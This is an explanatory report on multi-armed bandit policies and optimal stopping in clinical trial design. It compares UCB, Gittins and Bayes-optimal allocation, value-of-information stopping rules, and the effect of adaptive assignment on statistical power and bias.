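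Top-two sampling identifies a leading arm and a challenger and picks between them at random. Chick, Gans and Yapar (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Learning for Clinical Trials of Multiple Correlated Medical Interventions*, used a version based on the value of information. It usually runs the most valuable test, but runs the second most valuable one with a fixed probability. In simulations with 80 arms and that probability set to 20%, it needed about 7–15% more tests to reach a similarly good final choice than always running the most valuable test did. Picking an arm completely at random 20% of the time needed 25–30% more. Top-two sampling therefore adds randomness, which clinical trials need for other reasons, with fairly few extra tests.

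None of this helps when there are more arms than tests, as in the cancer-drug search. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues propose running Sequential Halving on random subsets of the arms, starting with small subsets and moving to larger ones. The aim is then to find a good arm rather than the best one.

They show that this can take surprisingly few tests. If the arms' quality tapers off in a certain regular way, the number of tests needed to come within ε of the best grows as 1/ε² and hardly depends on the number of arms, because adding arms also adds good ones. They found roughly this pattern among the best entries in a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. A drug search where only a handful of molecules work would be much harder.

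### What one test is worth in money

To decide how large the test budget should be, the hospital has to put a price on tests and a value on successes. In the example where the standard treatment works for 55% of patients, one test of the new treatment raises the expected success rate of the later choice by 0.058. If a success is worth, say, $20,000, the test is worth about $1,167 for each later patient.

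If the trial patient costs $100,000, the test pays for itself once 87 later patients benefit. That number accounts for a $1,000 loss for the trial patient, whose expected chance of success is five percentage points lower on the new treatment. At $8,500 per patient, the price Chick and colleagues use in a simulated trial, nine later patients are enough.

The value of a second test depends on the first result. If the new treatment succeeds in the first test, its estimated success rate rises to 66.7%. Another success would not change the choice, but a failure would lower the estimate to 50%, and the hospital would go back to the standard treatment. The chance of a failure is one in three, and switching back would then raise the success rate by five points, so the second test is worth 0.017 successes, or $333, per later patient. The test is worth its $100,000 cost only if there are at least 300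 later patients.

If the first test fails, the new treatment's estimate drops to 33.3%. One more success would raise it only to 50%, so a single further test is worth nothing, no matter how many later patients there are. But two more successes, which have a one-in-six chance, would raise it to 60%. The hospital could test once more, and then again only if that test succeeds. This costs an expected $138,000, including the patients' own losses, and 828 later patients are enough to cover it. With that many, a rule that looks only one test ahead would stop too early.

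### Optimal stopping

The exact solution adds a new option to Bellman's equation. Before each test, the hospital can stop and adopt the treatment that looks best. If P patients will later receive the chosen treatment and a test costs c, the value of the current belief is the larger of

- P × (highest estimated benefit now), if the hospital stops, and
- −c + (expected value of the belief after one more test), for the best choice of arm, if it continues.

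This is the form Chick and colleagues use, leaving out discounting and the cost of introducing a new treatment. Their basic model counts the benefit to later patients and the cost of the trial, but not the trial patients' outcomes. The idea is much older. Chernoff's *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials* (1967) analysed a related model that Anscombe, Colton and others had considered, and connected it to the bandit problem with one uncertain arm.

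In the standard bandit problem, the number of tests is fixed in advance. UCB1 has no stopping rule, so it keeps choosing treatments to test even when no further test is worth its price.

### Why the number of later patients sets the size of the trial

A simpler calculation shows how much P matters. Suppose the hospital chooses the size of the trial in advance and splits the trial's patients equally between two treatments. Its prior on the difference in success rates is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The difference in outcome between two patients, one on each treatment, has a variance of about 0.5, so 50 such pairs provide as much information as the prior.

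The knowledge gradient formula, with n pairs treated as one big test, gives an expected gain per later patient of

0.0399 × √(n / (n + 50)).

The table shows the best size if a success is worth $20,000 and each trial patient costs $100,000.

| Later patients | Best trial size | Cost of trial | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No trial | $0 | $0 |
| 10,000 | 12 patients | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |
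| 100,000 | 130 patients | $13 million | $47 million |
| 1,000,000 | 558 patients | $56 million | $679 million |

With fewer than about 1,800 later patients, no trial is worth its cost. For very large populations, the best size grows with the square root of P, so with a hundred times as many later patients, the best trial is about ten times as large. A tenfold fall in the price per patient has the same effect on the best size as a tenfold rise in P. A conventional power calculation gives 148 patients for the hospital's two treatments whether a thousand or a million people have the disease.

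A trial for a rare disease may include a large share of all patients with that disease. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* argues that the priority should then be to treat those patients as well as possible, because few people outside the trial can benefit from its results. This moves the objective back towards total benefit during testing.

P is hard to estimate because a new drug could replace the chosen treatment sooner than expected, and doctors may not follow the trial's recommendation. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and Chick, 2025) suggests multiplying the number of new cases per year by the number of years the decision will apply. For a company, the size of the market can also depend on the trial, for example when a longer trial uses up part of the patent's life (Alban, Chick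 and Forster, *Value-based clinical trials*, cited in Flight et al.).

### ProFHER, a trial that could have stopped early

*Cost-effective clinical trial design* (Forster, Brealey and colleagues, 2021) applied optimal stopping to a completed trial, ProFHER, which compared surgery with a sling for people who had broken the upper arm near the shoulder. British hospitals enrolled 250 patients between 2008 and 2011, and the trial cost about £1.47 million. In the trial, surgery was no more effective than a sling and cost £1,758 more per patient.

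To combine health and money, the researchers used quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They valued a QALY at £20,000 and subtracted the cost of treatment. By this measure, surgery was worth about £1,800 less per patient than a sling after one year.

Under the rule they tested, the trial first enrols 47 pairs of patients without any results, because outcomes take a year to arrive. It then checks the results after every ten pairs and stops enrolling if the estimated difference is so large, in either direction, that another pair isn't worth its cost of £4,080. Finally, it waits for the outcomes of the 47 pairs already in treatment and recommends whichever option looks better.

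With the actual data, the trial would have stopped after 107 pairs instead of 125. The recommendation would still have been the sling, and the trial would have cost about £73,000, or 5%, less. The saving is so small partly because results were delayed, and by the time 60 pairs had results, another 47 were already in the trial. The researchers also assumed that half of the spending during enrolment and follow-up would not fall with fewer patients.

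They then created 5,000 simulated trials by resampling the real data, and let each run for up to 250 pairs. On average, the trials stopped after 77 pairs, 38% fewer than the original, and saved £196,000, or 13% of the cost. The sling was recommended in 92% of the trials. More than a third stopped at the first check, with fewer than half the original number of patients. Forster and colleagues doubt that surgeons would change their practice because of such a small trial.

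The saving also comes with more wrong recommendations. With a maximum of 125 pairs, the stopping rule chose the sling 91.1% of the time and saved £210,000 on average, while a full trial of 125 pairs chose it 96.1% of the time. If the sling really is better by £1,800 per patient, the extra errors cost about £90 per later patient, so the saving covers them only if there are fewer than about 2,300 later patients.

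The stopping rule is designed to do best on average over the prior, so this doesn't mean it was miscalculated. The prior had only as much weight as two pairs of patients. Judging by the spread of the simulated results, that corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly £8,000 for the true difference, more than four times the difference ProFHER found. Such a prior makes large differences seem likely, and a trial can usually detect those quickly. A prior concentrated on smaller differences might have kept the trial going longer.

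Flight and colleagues collect similar re-analyses of three British trials. CACTUS tested computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, and HERO tested hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand. The sequential figures are averages over simulated trials, and net benefit is the value to later patients minus the cost of research.

| Trial | Original size | Sequential design | Change in net benefit |
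|---|---|---|---|
| ProFHER | 125 pairs | 73 pairs | +0.27% |
| CACTUS | 95 pairs | 166 pairs | +6.7% |
| HERO | 124 pairs | 174 pairs | +0.19% |

In two of the three cases, counting costs and benefits led to a larger trial. CACTUS gained most because its original size left a lot of doubt about which option was better value. The gains may be overstated because, as Flight and colleagues describe the calculation, they value each simulated trial by its own final estimate. A trial that wrongly favours surgery therefore still counts as producing a benefit.

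All three studies were retrospective analyses of finished trials. Flight and colleagues suggest that researchers first run the method alongside a conventional trial, without using it to make decisions. The method can't help if outcomes take as long to arrive as enrolment does, because every patient is then in the trial before the first result. This would happen at the hospital if it enrolled its 148 patients within 24 weeks and each outcome took 24 weeks.

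### Stopping with many arms

A computer can find the best stopping rule almost exactly for two treatments tested in pairs, but not for many arms, where approximate rules may do worse than a well-chosen fixed sample size. Chick and colleagues simulated a trial of 16 doses and a control, with 200,000 later patients and a cost of $8,500 per trial patient. They built the prior from a small pilot study. They also tried a more cautious prior, which raised every dose's estimate to a common high level and doubled the standard deviations, to avoid ruling out a dose too early.

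The table compares a fixed trial size, chosen by simulation to keep the total cost low, with a rule that could stop the trial at any time. Both used the knowledge gradient with correlated beliefs to choose doses. Total cost is the price of the trial plus the expected loss to later patients from not getting the best dose.

| Prior | Stopping | Average patients | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pilot study | Fixed size | 1,060 | $20.2 million |
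| From pilot study | Stopping rule | 541 | $24.7 million |
| Cautious | Fixed size | 565 | $15.9 million |
| Cautious | Stopping rule | 689 | $19.6 million |

The individual cost figures are rough, with standard errors of about $2–3 million, but the fixed size also did better in a separate experiment with 80 arms. The stopping rule probably did worse because it calculated the value of continuing as if all further tests would be on a single arm, which left out the benefit of switching between arms as results came in. In the 80-arm experiment, a cruder rule, which also fixed in advance how many more tests that arm would get, stopped after only 45 tests on average, and its total cost was about five times that of the best fixed size. Chick and colleagues suggest checking before each test whether some fixed number of further tests, spread adaptively over all the arms, would be worth the price.

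Deciding when to stop testing is easier when a single test reveals an arm's true value. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem known as Pandora's box. Each box costs something to open and contains an unknown prize, and you keep only the best prize you find. Weitzman gave every box an index, the value g at which the expected improvement over g equals the cost of opening the box.

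Suppose one box costs $10 to open and has a 50% chance of containing $100, while another costs $5 and has a 10% chance of containing $200. Both are otherwise empty. The $10 box's index g satisfies 0.5 × (100 − g) = 10, which gives $80. The $5 box's index satisfies 0.1 × (200 − g) = 5, which gives $150. It is best to open the $5 box first, although its average prize is only $20, compared with $50 for the other. If it contains $200, you stop, because $200 is more than the other box's index. Otherwise you open the $10 box.

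*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends this rule to correlated beliefs and to tests with different costs. For example, when tuning a machine-learning model, some settings take much longer to try than others. The experimenter stops when no untested option has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it. The paper proves that, with suitable ways of choosing tests, the expected final regret plus the total cost of testing is no greater than if the experimenter had stopped after the first test.

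That is a modest guarantee, but Xie and colleagues report that many other combinations of test policy and stopping rule fail to meet it in practice. One common rule uses upper and lower confidence bounds and stops when they show that little final regret remains. It gives a good final choice but often leads to too much spending on tests, because it ignores their price. In the paper's experiments, the new rule usually did at least as well as the alternatives.

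This model doesn't fit a clinical trial well. Expected improvement overstates the value of noisy tests, so the trial could go on too long. The corresponding rule for noisy tests multiplies the knowledge gradient by the number of later patients and compares the result with the price of a test, though it can stop too soon, as in the 55% example.

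## How much does UCB lose with few samples, and does tuning recover it?

UCB1 loses about 8 successes in the hospital's trial, more than twice the loss of the best policy and a little over half the loss from an equal split. Villar and Jacko calculated these losses exactly, using backward recursion, for 148 patients and success rates of 30% and 50%. The policies that need a prior start from Beta(1,1) for both treatments. The last column is the standard deviation of the number of successes.

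| Policy | Expected successes | Lost successes | Patients on the better treatment | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 59.2 | 14.8 | 50% | 6.0 |
| UCB, coefficient 2 (UCB1) | 65.9 | 8.1 | 73% | 6.5 |
| UCB, coefficient 1 | 67.6 | 6.4 | 79% | 6.7 |
| UCB, coefficient 0.5 | 69.2 | 4.8 | 84% | 6.9 |
| UCB, coefficient 0.18 | 70.4 | 3.6 | 88% | 7.7 |
| UCB, coefficient 0 | 64.9 | 9.1 | 69% | 14.5 |
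| Whittle index | 70.7 | 3.3 | 89% | 8.2 |
| Bayes-optimal | 70.7 | 3.3 | 89% | 8.0 |
| Perfect knowledge | 74.0 | 0 | 100% | 6.1 |

The Bayes-optimal policy gains 11.5 successes over an equal split, and UCB1 gains 6.7, or 58% as many. Setting UCB's coefficient to 1 raises that share to 73%, and setting it to 0.18 raises it to 97%. The tuned UCB policy then gets about one fewer success than the Bayes-optimal policy in every three trials.

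These differences are too small to see in a single trial, because even if every patient got the better treatment, luck alone would give the number of successes a standard deviation of 6. The Bayes-optimal policy produces 4.8 more successes than UCB1 on average. At $20,000 per success, that gain is worth about $96,000, which is small compared with a trial that costs $5 million or more, but the hospital can get it with a fraction of a second of computing.

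The policies with higher average rewards also vary more. The share of patients on the better treatment has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points under UCB1 and 17 under the Bayes-optimal policy. A policy that commits early usually commits to the better treatment, but when it doesn't, many patients get the worse one.

UCB1 falls further behind with more treatments. Villar and Jacko also reprint simulations of a trial with 423 patients and four treatments, three of which work for 30% of patients and one for 50%. Perfect knowledge would give 211.5 successes. The Gittins index rule with a discount factor of 0.99 averaged 198.3, UCB1 171.7 and an equal split 148.0. Compared with perfect knowledge, UCB1 lost about three times as many successes as the Gittins rule, because it kept returning to three inferior treatments, whereas a two-treatment trial has only one.

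All of these figures are for trials in which each outcome arrives before the next patient does. Villar and Jacko describe a 2021 study in which Williamson and colleagues tested the Bayes-optimal policy in a 75-patient trial, with each result arriving 25 patients late. With success rates of 50% and 10%, the policy still put about 30% more patients on the better treatment than an equal split did. Villar and Jacko know of no similar test for UCB policies.

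### Larger trials

Jacko made the same kind of exact calculation for trials of up to 2,400 patients, using four pairs of success rates, with the two rates in each pair 20 percentage points apart. Each cell below gives the successes lost with 120 patients, then with 1,200.

| Policy | 10% and 30% | 30% and 50% | 50% and 70% | 70% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 12 → 120 | 12 → 120 | 12 → 120 | 12 → 120 |
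| UCB, coefficient 2 | 7.0 → 28.8 | 6.9 → 28.7 | 6.8 → 28.6 | 6.8 → 28.5 |
| UCB, coefficient 1 | 5.6 → 18.4 | 5.6 → 18.2 | 5.5 → 18.1 | 5.3 → 18.1 |
| UCB, coefficient 0.18 | 2.8 → 5.0 | 3.4 → 5.9 | 3.7 → 7.5 | 2.8 → 6.0 |
| Knowledge gradient | 2.5 → 2.9 | 3.1 → 11.1 | 3.8 → 24.1 | 4.5 → 37.9 |
| Bayes-optimal | 2.5 → 4.2 | 3.1 → 4.9 | 3.1 → 4.7 | 2.4 → 2.5 |

Jacko calls it a myth that UCB policies are close to optimal. He puts their losses at 5 to 10 times the optimum for coefficients of 1 and 2, and at around twice the optimum for 0.18. His figures for 1,200 patients vary slightly more, from 6 to 11 times the optimum for a coefficient of 2, from 4 to 7 times for 1, and from 1.2 to 2.4 times for 0.18.

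At 148 patients, UCB1's loss is only 2.4 times the optimum, because every policy needs its first few dozen patients to find out which treatment is better, and the losses from this make up much of the total in a small trial. Between 148 and 1,200 patients, with success rates of 30% and 50%, the Bayes-optimal policy loses only another 1.6 successes, because by then it has nearly always settled on the better treatment. UCB1 loses another 20.6, because its bonus means it keeps assigning patients to the worse one.

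UCB1 loses 2.8 more successes per hundred patients than the Bayes-optimal policy in a trial of 60, 3.2 more in a trial of 148 and 2.0 more in a trial of 1,200, so a low ratio doesn't mean that small trials suit it. The hospital's trial is close to the worst size for UCB1 because it is large enough for the policy to waste patients but too small for that waste to become a small share of the total.

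Some much simpler rules also beat UCB1. Jacko tried one that, in a trial of 120 patients, gives about the first 22 the treatment with fewer failures so far and the rest the treatment with the higher estimated success rate. It loses between 2.4 and 3.6 successes across the four scenarios, at most 17% more than the optimal policy loses. Jacko chose the length of the opening phase after only a small numerical study, so a better length may exist.

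### Choosing a smaller coefficient

The value of 0.18 comes from Jacko's numerical experiments, and Villar and Jacko cite a later study that arrived at 0.19. To see what a smaller coefficient changes, suppose the new treatment works half the time but fails for its first five patients, which has a one in 32 chance of happening, while the standard treatment works for exactly 30% of everyone else. UCB then won't try the new treatment again until that treatment's bonus has grown enough.

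| Coefficient | Total patients treated before the new treatment gets a sixth patient |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 0.18 | 85 |
| 0 | It never does |

With a coefficient of 0.18, UCB recovers from this bad start only after more than half the trial, but it wastes far fewer patients in the other 31 cases. With a coefficient of 0, it also avoids wasting those patients but can't recover from the bad start, so its results are poor on average and vary widely.

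Setting the coefficient too low does more harm than setting it too high. Raising it from the best value, 0.18, to 0.25 reduces successes by 0.13, and raising it to 0.5 reduces them by 1.1. Lowering it to 0 reduces them by 5.5. A hospital that isn't sure of the best value should therefore choose one that is somewhat too high, which also makes the results less variable.

The guarantee no longer applies with the smaller coefficient. Villar and Jacko write that the existing proofs need a coefficient above 1, and even the lower limit of 0.5 that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report is well above 0.18. Near the end of the trial, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound on the chance that a treatment's true success rate exceeds its index is about one in six. For a treatment that works about half the time, the true chance is closer to 3%, because the bonus is then 1.9 standard deviations of the estimate. That is similar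 to an ordinary confidence limit, whereas UCB1's bonus is 6.3 standard deviations.

With 120 patients, 0.18 stays within 20% of the optimum in all four of Jacko's scenarios, but these share the same 20-point gap between treatments, so the value may not carry over to other trials. If the gap were only 5 points, the best value might be different, though a poor choice would also lose fewer successes. Even giving all 148 patients the worse treatment would lose 7.4 successes, fewer than UCB1 loses at the current gap.

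The best coefficient also depends on the objective. On his web page *Optimal Learning*, Powell notes that the same UCB policy can serve in the laboratory or in the field if the experimenter tunes it separately for each. Jacko chose 0.18 to increase successes during the trial. That value assigns few patients to the worse treatment, which weakens the comparison at the end. In the simulations of *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025), the Gittins index and a Bayesian UCB policy also often did more for patients than cautious designs but supported less reliable conclusions.

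### UCB as an approximation to the Gittins index

The success of the tuned policy is less surprising in light of a theorem about the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless trial with discounting. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, considers an arm with normally distributed outcomes. If the belief about the arm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the discount factor is d, then

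Gittins index = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(d) + an error that vanishes as d approaches 1.

Here Φ⁻¹(d) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability d. When d = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(d) is 2.33 and the formula gives the 99th percentile of the belief. A Bayesian UCB policy also scores each option by a high percentile of the belief, so for someone patient enough, choosing the option with the highest score is nearly the same as choosing the one with the highest Gittins index.

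The proof sets upper and lower limits on the index by considering a fee for each use of the arm. For the upper limit, Russo imagines that a single test reveals the arm's true average. This can only help the experimenter, so the highest fee worth paying for such an arm is at least as high as the real index. For the lower limit, he considers a crude plan of testing the arm a fixed number of times and then either keeping it forever or dropping it. The real index must be at least as high as the highest fee at which this plan is worthwhile. As d approaches 1, any loss during the fixed tests becomes negligible compared with all future rewards, and the two limits meet.

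In a small trial, the fixed tests can use a large share of the patients. With d = 0.99, the expected length of the trial is 100 patients. For an untried treatment with a Beta(1,1) belief, the noise in one outcome has about twice the variance of the belief, and Russo's formula then gives 43 fixed tests.

The approximation is correspondingly loose. The 99th percentile of a Beta(1,1) belief is 0.99, while the Gittins index of an untried treatment is 0.87, or about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The theorem doesn't strictly cover success-or-failure outcomes, but the direction of the error fits Russo's own warning that a UCB policy, unlike the Gittins index, doesn't account for the horizon and the noise, and can explore wastefully when the noise is large relative to the horizon. Lowering the coefficient is a crude correction that brings the bonus much closer to the one implied by the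 Gittins index.

The Gittins index has the opposite weakness in very long runs. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that the index may try the best arm only a limited number of times and never identify it. If later rewards count in full, it can then do far worse than UCB policies or Thompson sampling. This matters to an advertiser with millions of impressions, but the problem doesn't appear in the hospital's trial, where simulations reprinted by Villar and Jacko give the Gittins rule 70.2 successes and Thompson sampling 64.9, slightly fewer than UCB1.

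UCB policies also remain easy to compute when there are too many arms for backward recursion. A UCB policy with a low coefficient is then one of the few options that needs neither a table of indices nor a prior, although someone still has to choose the coefficient.

### What tuning requires

In Powell's comparison of interval estimation with the knowledge gradient, tuning changed which policy did better. Interval estimation did much worse than the knowledge gradient when its multiple of the standard deviation was set to zero, but did better when the multiple was about 1.7. *Optimal Learning* calls this result surprising because the arms were correlated and only the knowledge gradient takes correlations into account when it chooses a test.

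Powell attributes this to the simulations used for tuning, which updated beliefs about related arms after every test. The multiple that did best in those simulations was therefore the one that worked best with correlated learning, so the tuning indirectly accounted for the correlations. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier had earlier reported that the knowledge gradient outperformed many other policies in simulations with correlated arms, but Powell's later test suggests that a well-tuned competing policy with the same beliefs can match it.

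Powell's objection that tuning takes too many simulations (10,000 for each candidate value in his test) is too strong for a trial like the hospital's. The number needed depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Given the averages and spreads that Villar and Jacko report, the difference between coefficients of 2 and 0.18 reaches two standard errors after only about 21 simulated trials of each policy. Separating 0.25 from 0.18 takes about 25,000, but those two differ by only 0.13 successes on average. With two treatments, the hospital can also skip simulation and calculate each coefficient's performance exactly.

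Powell's objection is stronger when each simulation is slow, as it might be for a model of a chemical process. Every simulator also needs someone to supply the true values of the arms. To simulate a trial of two treatments, the hospital has to decide which pairs of success rates to try and how much weight to give each pair, which means choosing a prior.

A tuned UCB policy therefore still depends on prior knowledge, but it uses the prior only to set the coefficient. This wastes information if the prior is good. For two treatments, a hospital that can write down a prior for tuning could give it to the Bayes-optimal policy instead and do at least as well on average. If the prior is bad, the coefficient may be poorly chosen, but the policy still compares the treatments using only the patients' results.

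### When the prior is wrong

The knowledge gradient's performance varies widely across Jacko's scenarios. When the treatments work for 10% and 30% of patients, in trials of 180 patients or more, it has the lowest loss of any policy he tested, including the Bayes-optimal policy. In smaller trials, using the treatment with the higher estimate does slightly better still. At 30% and 50%, the knowledge gradient matches the Bayes-optimal policy up to about 120 patients and then falls behind. At 70% and 90%, it loses 37.9 successes out of a possible 1,080 in the largest trial in the table, more than UCB1 does.

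Much of this pattern comes from the prior. Beta(1,1) sets the initial estimate of each treatment's success rate at 50%. If the true rates are 10% and 30%, that estimate is too high. The estimate for whichever treatment the hospital tries first soon falls, and the policy switches to the other. If the true rates are 70% and 90%, the initial estimate is too low. One success with the 70% treatment raises its estimate to 67%, while the estimate for the untried 90% treatment stays at 50%, so the policy may keep choosing the 70% treatment.

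Jacko's figures can be used to estimate how often a policy settles permanently on the worse treatment. If this happens in some fraction of trials, each additional patient raises the policy's average loss by 0.2 successes times that fraction. The growth in losses between 600 and 1,200 patients implies roughly the following chances.

| Success rates | Always use the higher estimate | Knowledge gradient |
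|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 30% and 50% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% and 70% | 22% | 9% |
| 70% and 90% | 31% | 15% |

The Bayes-optimal policy starts from the same prior and loses at most 4.9 successes in each of the four scenarios. A vague prior that is wrong does a lot of harm to a policy that looks at most one test ahead, but little to one that plans for the whole trial, because that policy tests both treatments properly before it commits.

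Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, turn this effect to their advantage. Their policy never explores deliberately. After trying each arm once, it always picks the arm with the highest score

(successes + a) / (tests + b),

where a and b are the numbers of imaginary successes and imaginary tests. With a = 1 and b = 2, this is the estimate from a Beta(1,1) prior. Zhou and colleagues instead choose a and b so that a/b is at least as high as the best arm's true success rate, which amounts to a deliberately optimistic prior.

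Suppose a = 3 and b = 4, and the new treatment fails for its first patient while the standard one works. Their scores are then 0.60 and 0.80, so the next patient gets the standard treatment. If it fails for the next two patients, its score drops to 0.57 and the patient after them gets the new treatment. Without the imaginary results, the new treatment's score would stay at zero and it would never be tried again.

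Zhou and colleagues split the loss into two parts. The first is the loss from trying worse arms before abandoning them, which grows with the number of imaginary results. The second is, for each worse arm, the number of tests times the chance of settling on that arm times its gap, and it shrinks exponentially as imaginary results are added. A UCB policy is designed to drive the second part to zero, which requires exploring forever. In a trial with a fixed end, it is better to accept a small chance of settling on the wrong arm if that avoids enough exploration.

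They give rules for choosing a and b, some of which don't require knowing the horizon or the arms' success rates. In their experiments, the resulting policies consistently matched or beat Thompson sampling, optimistic Gittins indices (an approximation to the Gittins index), and information-directed sampling, which weighs a test's expected loss against the information it provides. As with the tuned UCB policy, the advantage comes from exploring less than the long-run theory requires.

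Overestimating a treatment is safer than underestimating it, because the hospital will try the treatment and learn how well it works. If the hospital underestimates the treatment, it may never try it. Suppose doctors know that the standard treatment works for 30% of patients. The new one works for 50%, but their prior for it is Beta(1,6), which has a mean of 14%. One success would raise the estimate only to 25%, still below 30%, so the knowledge gradient for testing it is zero. Under this policy, all 148 patients get the standard treatment, which loses 29.6 successes on average.

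The Bayes-optimal policy tries the new treatment because, with that belief, the treatment's index is above 0.30, but a few early failures would make the policy abandon it permanently. A UCB policy doesn't use the doctors' opinion, so UCB1 would lose about 8 successes and the tuned version about 4, the same as if the doctors had no opinion. Here, a policy that can't use a prior is clearly the better choice.

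Villar and Jacko used a Beta(1,1) prior, which contains almost no information, so their comparisons understate how much a good prior can help. They suggest two ways to use prior knowledge without relying on it too heavily. The hospital can give the prior less weight as results come in. If nobody trusts the earlier data, it can instead start with a phase of equal randomisation and use those results as the prior for the rest of the trial.

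## Why do clinical trials seldom use either kind of policy?

A clinical trial has to convince people who had no part in it. The hospital with 148 patients might be satisfied if it ends up using the better treatment, but a drug company has to persuade a regulator that its treatment works, and doctors elsewhere want to know how well. UCB and Bayes-optimal policies produce more successes than an equal split because they give fewer patients the treatment that looks worse, but they also collect less evidence about that treatment, which weakens the final comparison.

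Villar and Jacko list what different groups want from a confirmatory trial, the kind that companies run to get a drug approved. Regulators typically allow at most a 2.5% chance that a treatment no better than the existing one will pass the test. The company wants power of 80% or 90% and as few patients as possible, since a short trial costs less and leaves more time to sell the drug under patent. Doctors and the agencies that judge value for money want an accurate estimate of the benefit. Patients' organisations want good outcomes for the people in the trial, but don't usually design it. The 11 or 12 extra successes that the Bayes-optimal policy would bring the hospital's patients do little for a company's application.

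### Random assignment and blinding

Trials assign treatments at random partly so that nobody can predict who will get what. A doctor who knew the next assignment might hold back a very ill patient until a favourite treatment came up. That treatment would then get sicker patients and look worse than it is.

UCB1 and the Bayes-optimal policy make no random choices except to break ties, so anyone who knows the results so far can work out the next assignment. Conventional trials are also partly predictable, because they usually assign patients in blocks, for example 30 to each treatment in every 60. Someone who kept count could predict the last few assignments in a block, but would learn nothing from this about which treatment was ahead.

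In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who is getting which treatment. Blinding is harder to maintain when assignments depend on results. If doctors can recognise one treatment by its side effects, and nine of the last ten patients seem to have had it, they can guess that it is performing better. Their expectations may then influence how they judge the next patient's progress.

### How favouring one treatment weakens the test

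Suppose the hospital compares its treatments with a one-sided z-test at the 5% level. It divides the observed difference in success rates by the standard error of that difference, and concludes that the new treatment is better if the result is above 1.645. With success rates p₁ and p₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, the standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 74 patients on each treatment, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.079, so the true difference of 0.2 is 2.5 standard errors. The Bayes-optimal policy splits patients about 131 to 17 on average. This raises the standard error to 0.119, and the same difference is only 1.7 standard errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group of 17, so adding more patients to the larger group would hardly reduce it.

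Villar and Jacko calculated the power of each policy exactly, along with its false-positive rate when both treatments work for 30% of patients. The last two columns use Fisher's exact test, also at the 5% level, which is more cautious than the z-test.

| Policy | Power, z-test | False positives, z-test | Power, Fisher | False positives, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 81% | 5.1% | 59% | 2.4% |
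| UCB, coefficient 2 (UCB1) | 79% | 6.3% | 50% | 3.3% |
| UCB, coefficient 0.5 | 65% | 8.9% | 31% | 5.0% |
| UCB, coefficient 0.18 | 36% | 9.1% | 10% | 4.7% |
| Bayes-optimal | 26% | 7.3% | 8% | 2.8% |

UCB1 explores more than is good for the patients in the trial, but this exploration gives it nearly as much statistical power as equal randomisation. Lowering its exploration coefficient to 0.18 gains 4.5 successes but cuts the power by more than half.

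The Bayes-optimal policy has even less power than its average split suggests. Its power is 26%, whereas a trial that fixed the groups at 131 and 17 patients in advance would have power of about 50%. The policy sometimes drops the worse treatment after only a handful of patients have received it, all without success. Villar and Jacko's z-test requires at least one success and one failure on each treatment, so it cannot detect a difference in those trials. A hospital that knew the better treatment and gave it to everyone would get the most successes possible, but its test would have zero power.

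A larger trial wouldn't help much. According to Jacko's figures, the Bayes-optimal policy gives the worse treatment to only about 25 patients in a trial of 1,200, eight more than in a trial of 148.

The Bayes-optimal policy usually settles on the better treatment despite its low statistical power, but the hospital couldn't prove to anyone else that the treatment was better.

### False positives and biased estimates

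The z-test assumes that the averages are roughly normal and that the group sizes don't depend on the results. Even under equal randomisation, the averages depart slightly from normal, which is why the test's false-positive rate there is 5.1%. Adaptive policies also make the group sizes depend on the results.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a treatment works for half of patients, and the hospital gives it to one patient and then to a second only if the first does well. There is a 50% chance that the first patient fails, which leaves an average of 0. There is a 25% chance of two successes, for an average of 1, and a 25% chance of a success followed by a failure, for an average of 0.5. The expected average is

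0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375,

although the true success rate is 0.5. After a bad start, the hospital stops collecting the data that could correct the average. After a good start it continues, and later results tend to pull the average down.

The usual estimates after an adaptive trial therefore tend to be too low, especially for a treatment the policy abandoned early. Villar and Jacko note that they can also be too high, and that unbiased estimates exist but are less precise. If the abandoned treatment is the standard one, the new treatment's advantage will look too large, and a health service might pay too much for it.

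The z-test also overstates the adaptive policies' power, because a test that produces more false positives also detects more real differences. Under Fisher's test, which keeps false positives to 5% or less for every policy in the table, UCB1's power is nine percentage points below that of equal randomisation, compared with two under the z-test.

Fisher's test isn't exact for an adaptive trial, because it treats the group sizes as fixed. When Villar and Jacko ran it at the 9% level, the false-positive rate was 10.5% for UCB with a coefficient of 0.25, and as high as 11.6% for one version of the Bayes-optimal policy. They believe this was the first report of Fisher's test having a false-positive rate above the chosen level.

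### Tests that take the policy into account

A test can be exact if it accounts for how the policy assigned patients. If the two treatments are equally good, a patient's chance of success doesn't depend on which one they get, so given 60 successes among 148 patients, every order of successes and failures is equally likely. For a policy without random choices, a computer could in principle replay the trial with each possible order and record the final difference between the two treatments. If fewer than 5% of the orders produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the hospital can conclude that the treatments differ.

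A trial's results can arrive in far too many orders to replay one by one, but a program can group the orders that lead to the same counts of successes and failures. *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that handles up to 1,000 participants, up from an earlier limit of around 100.

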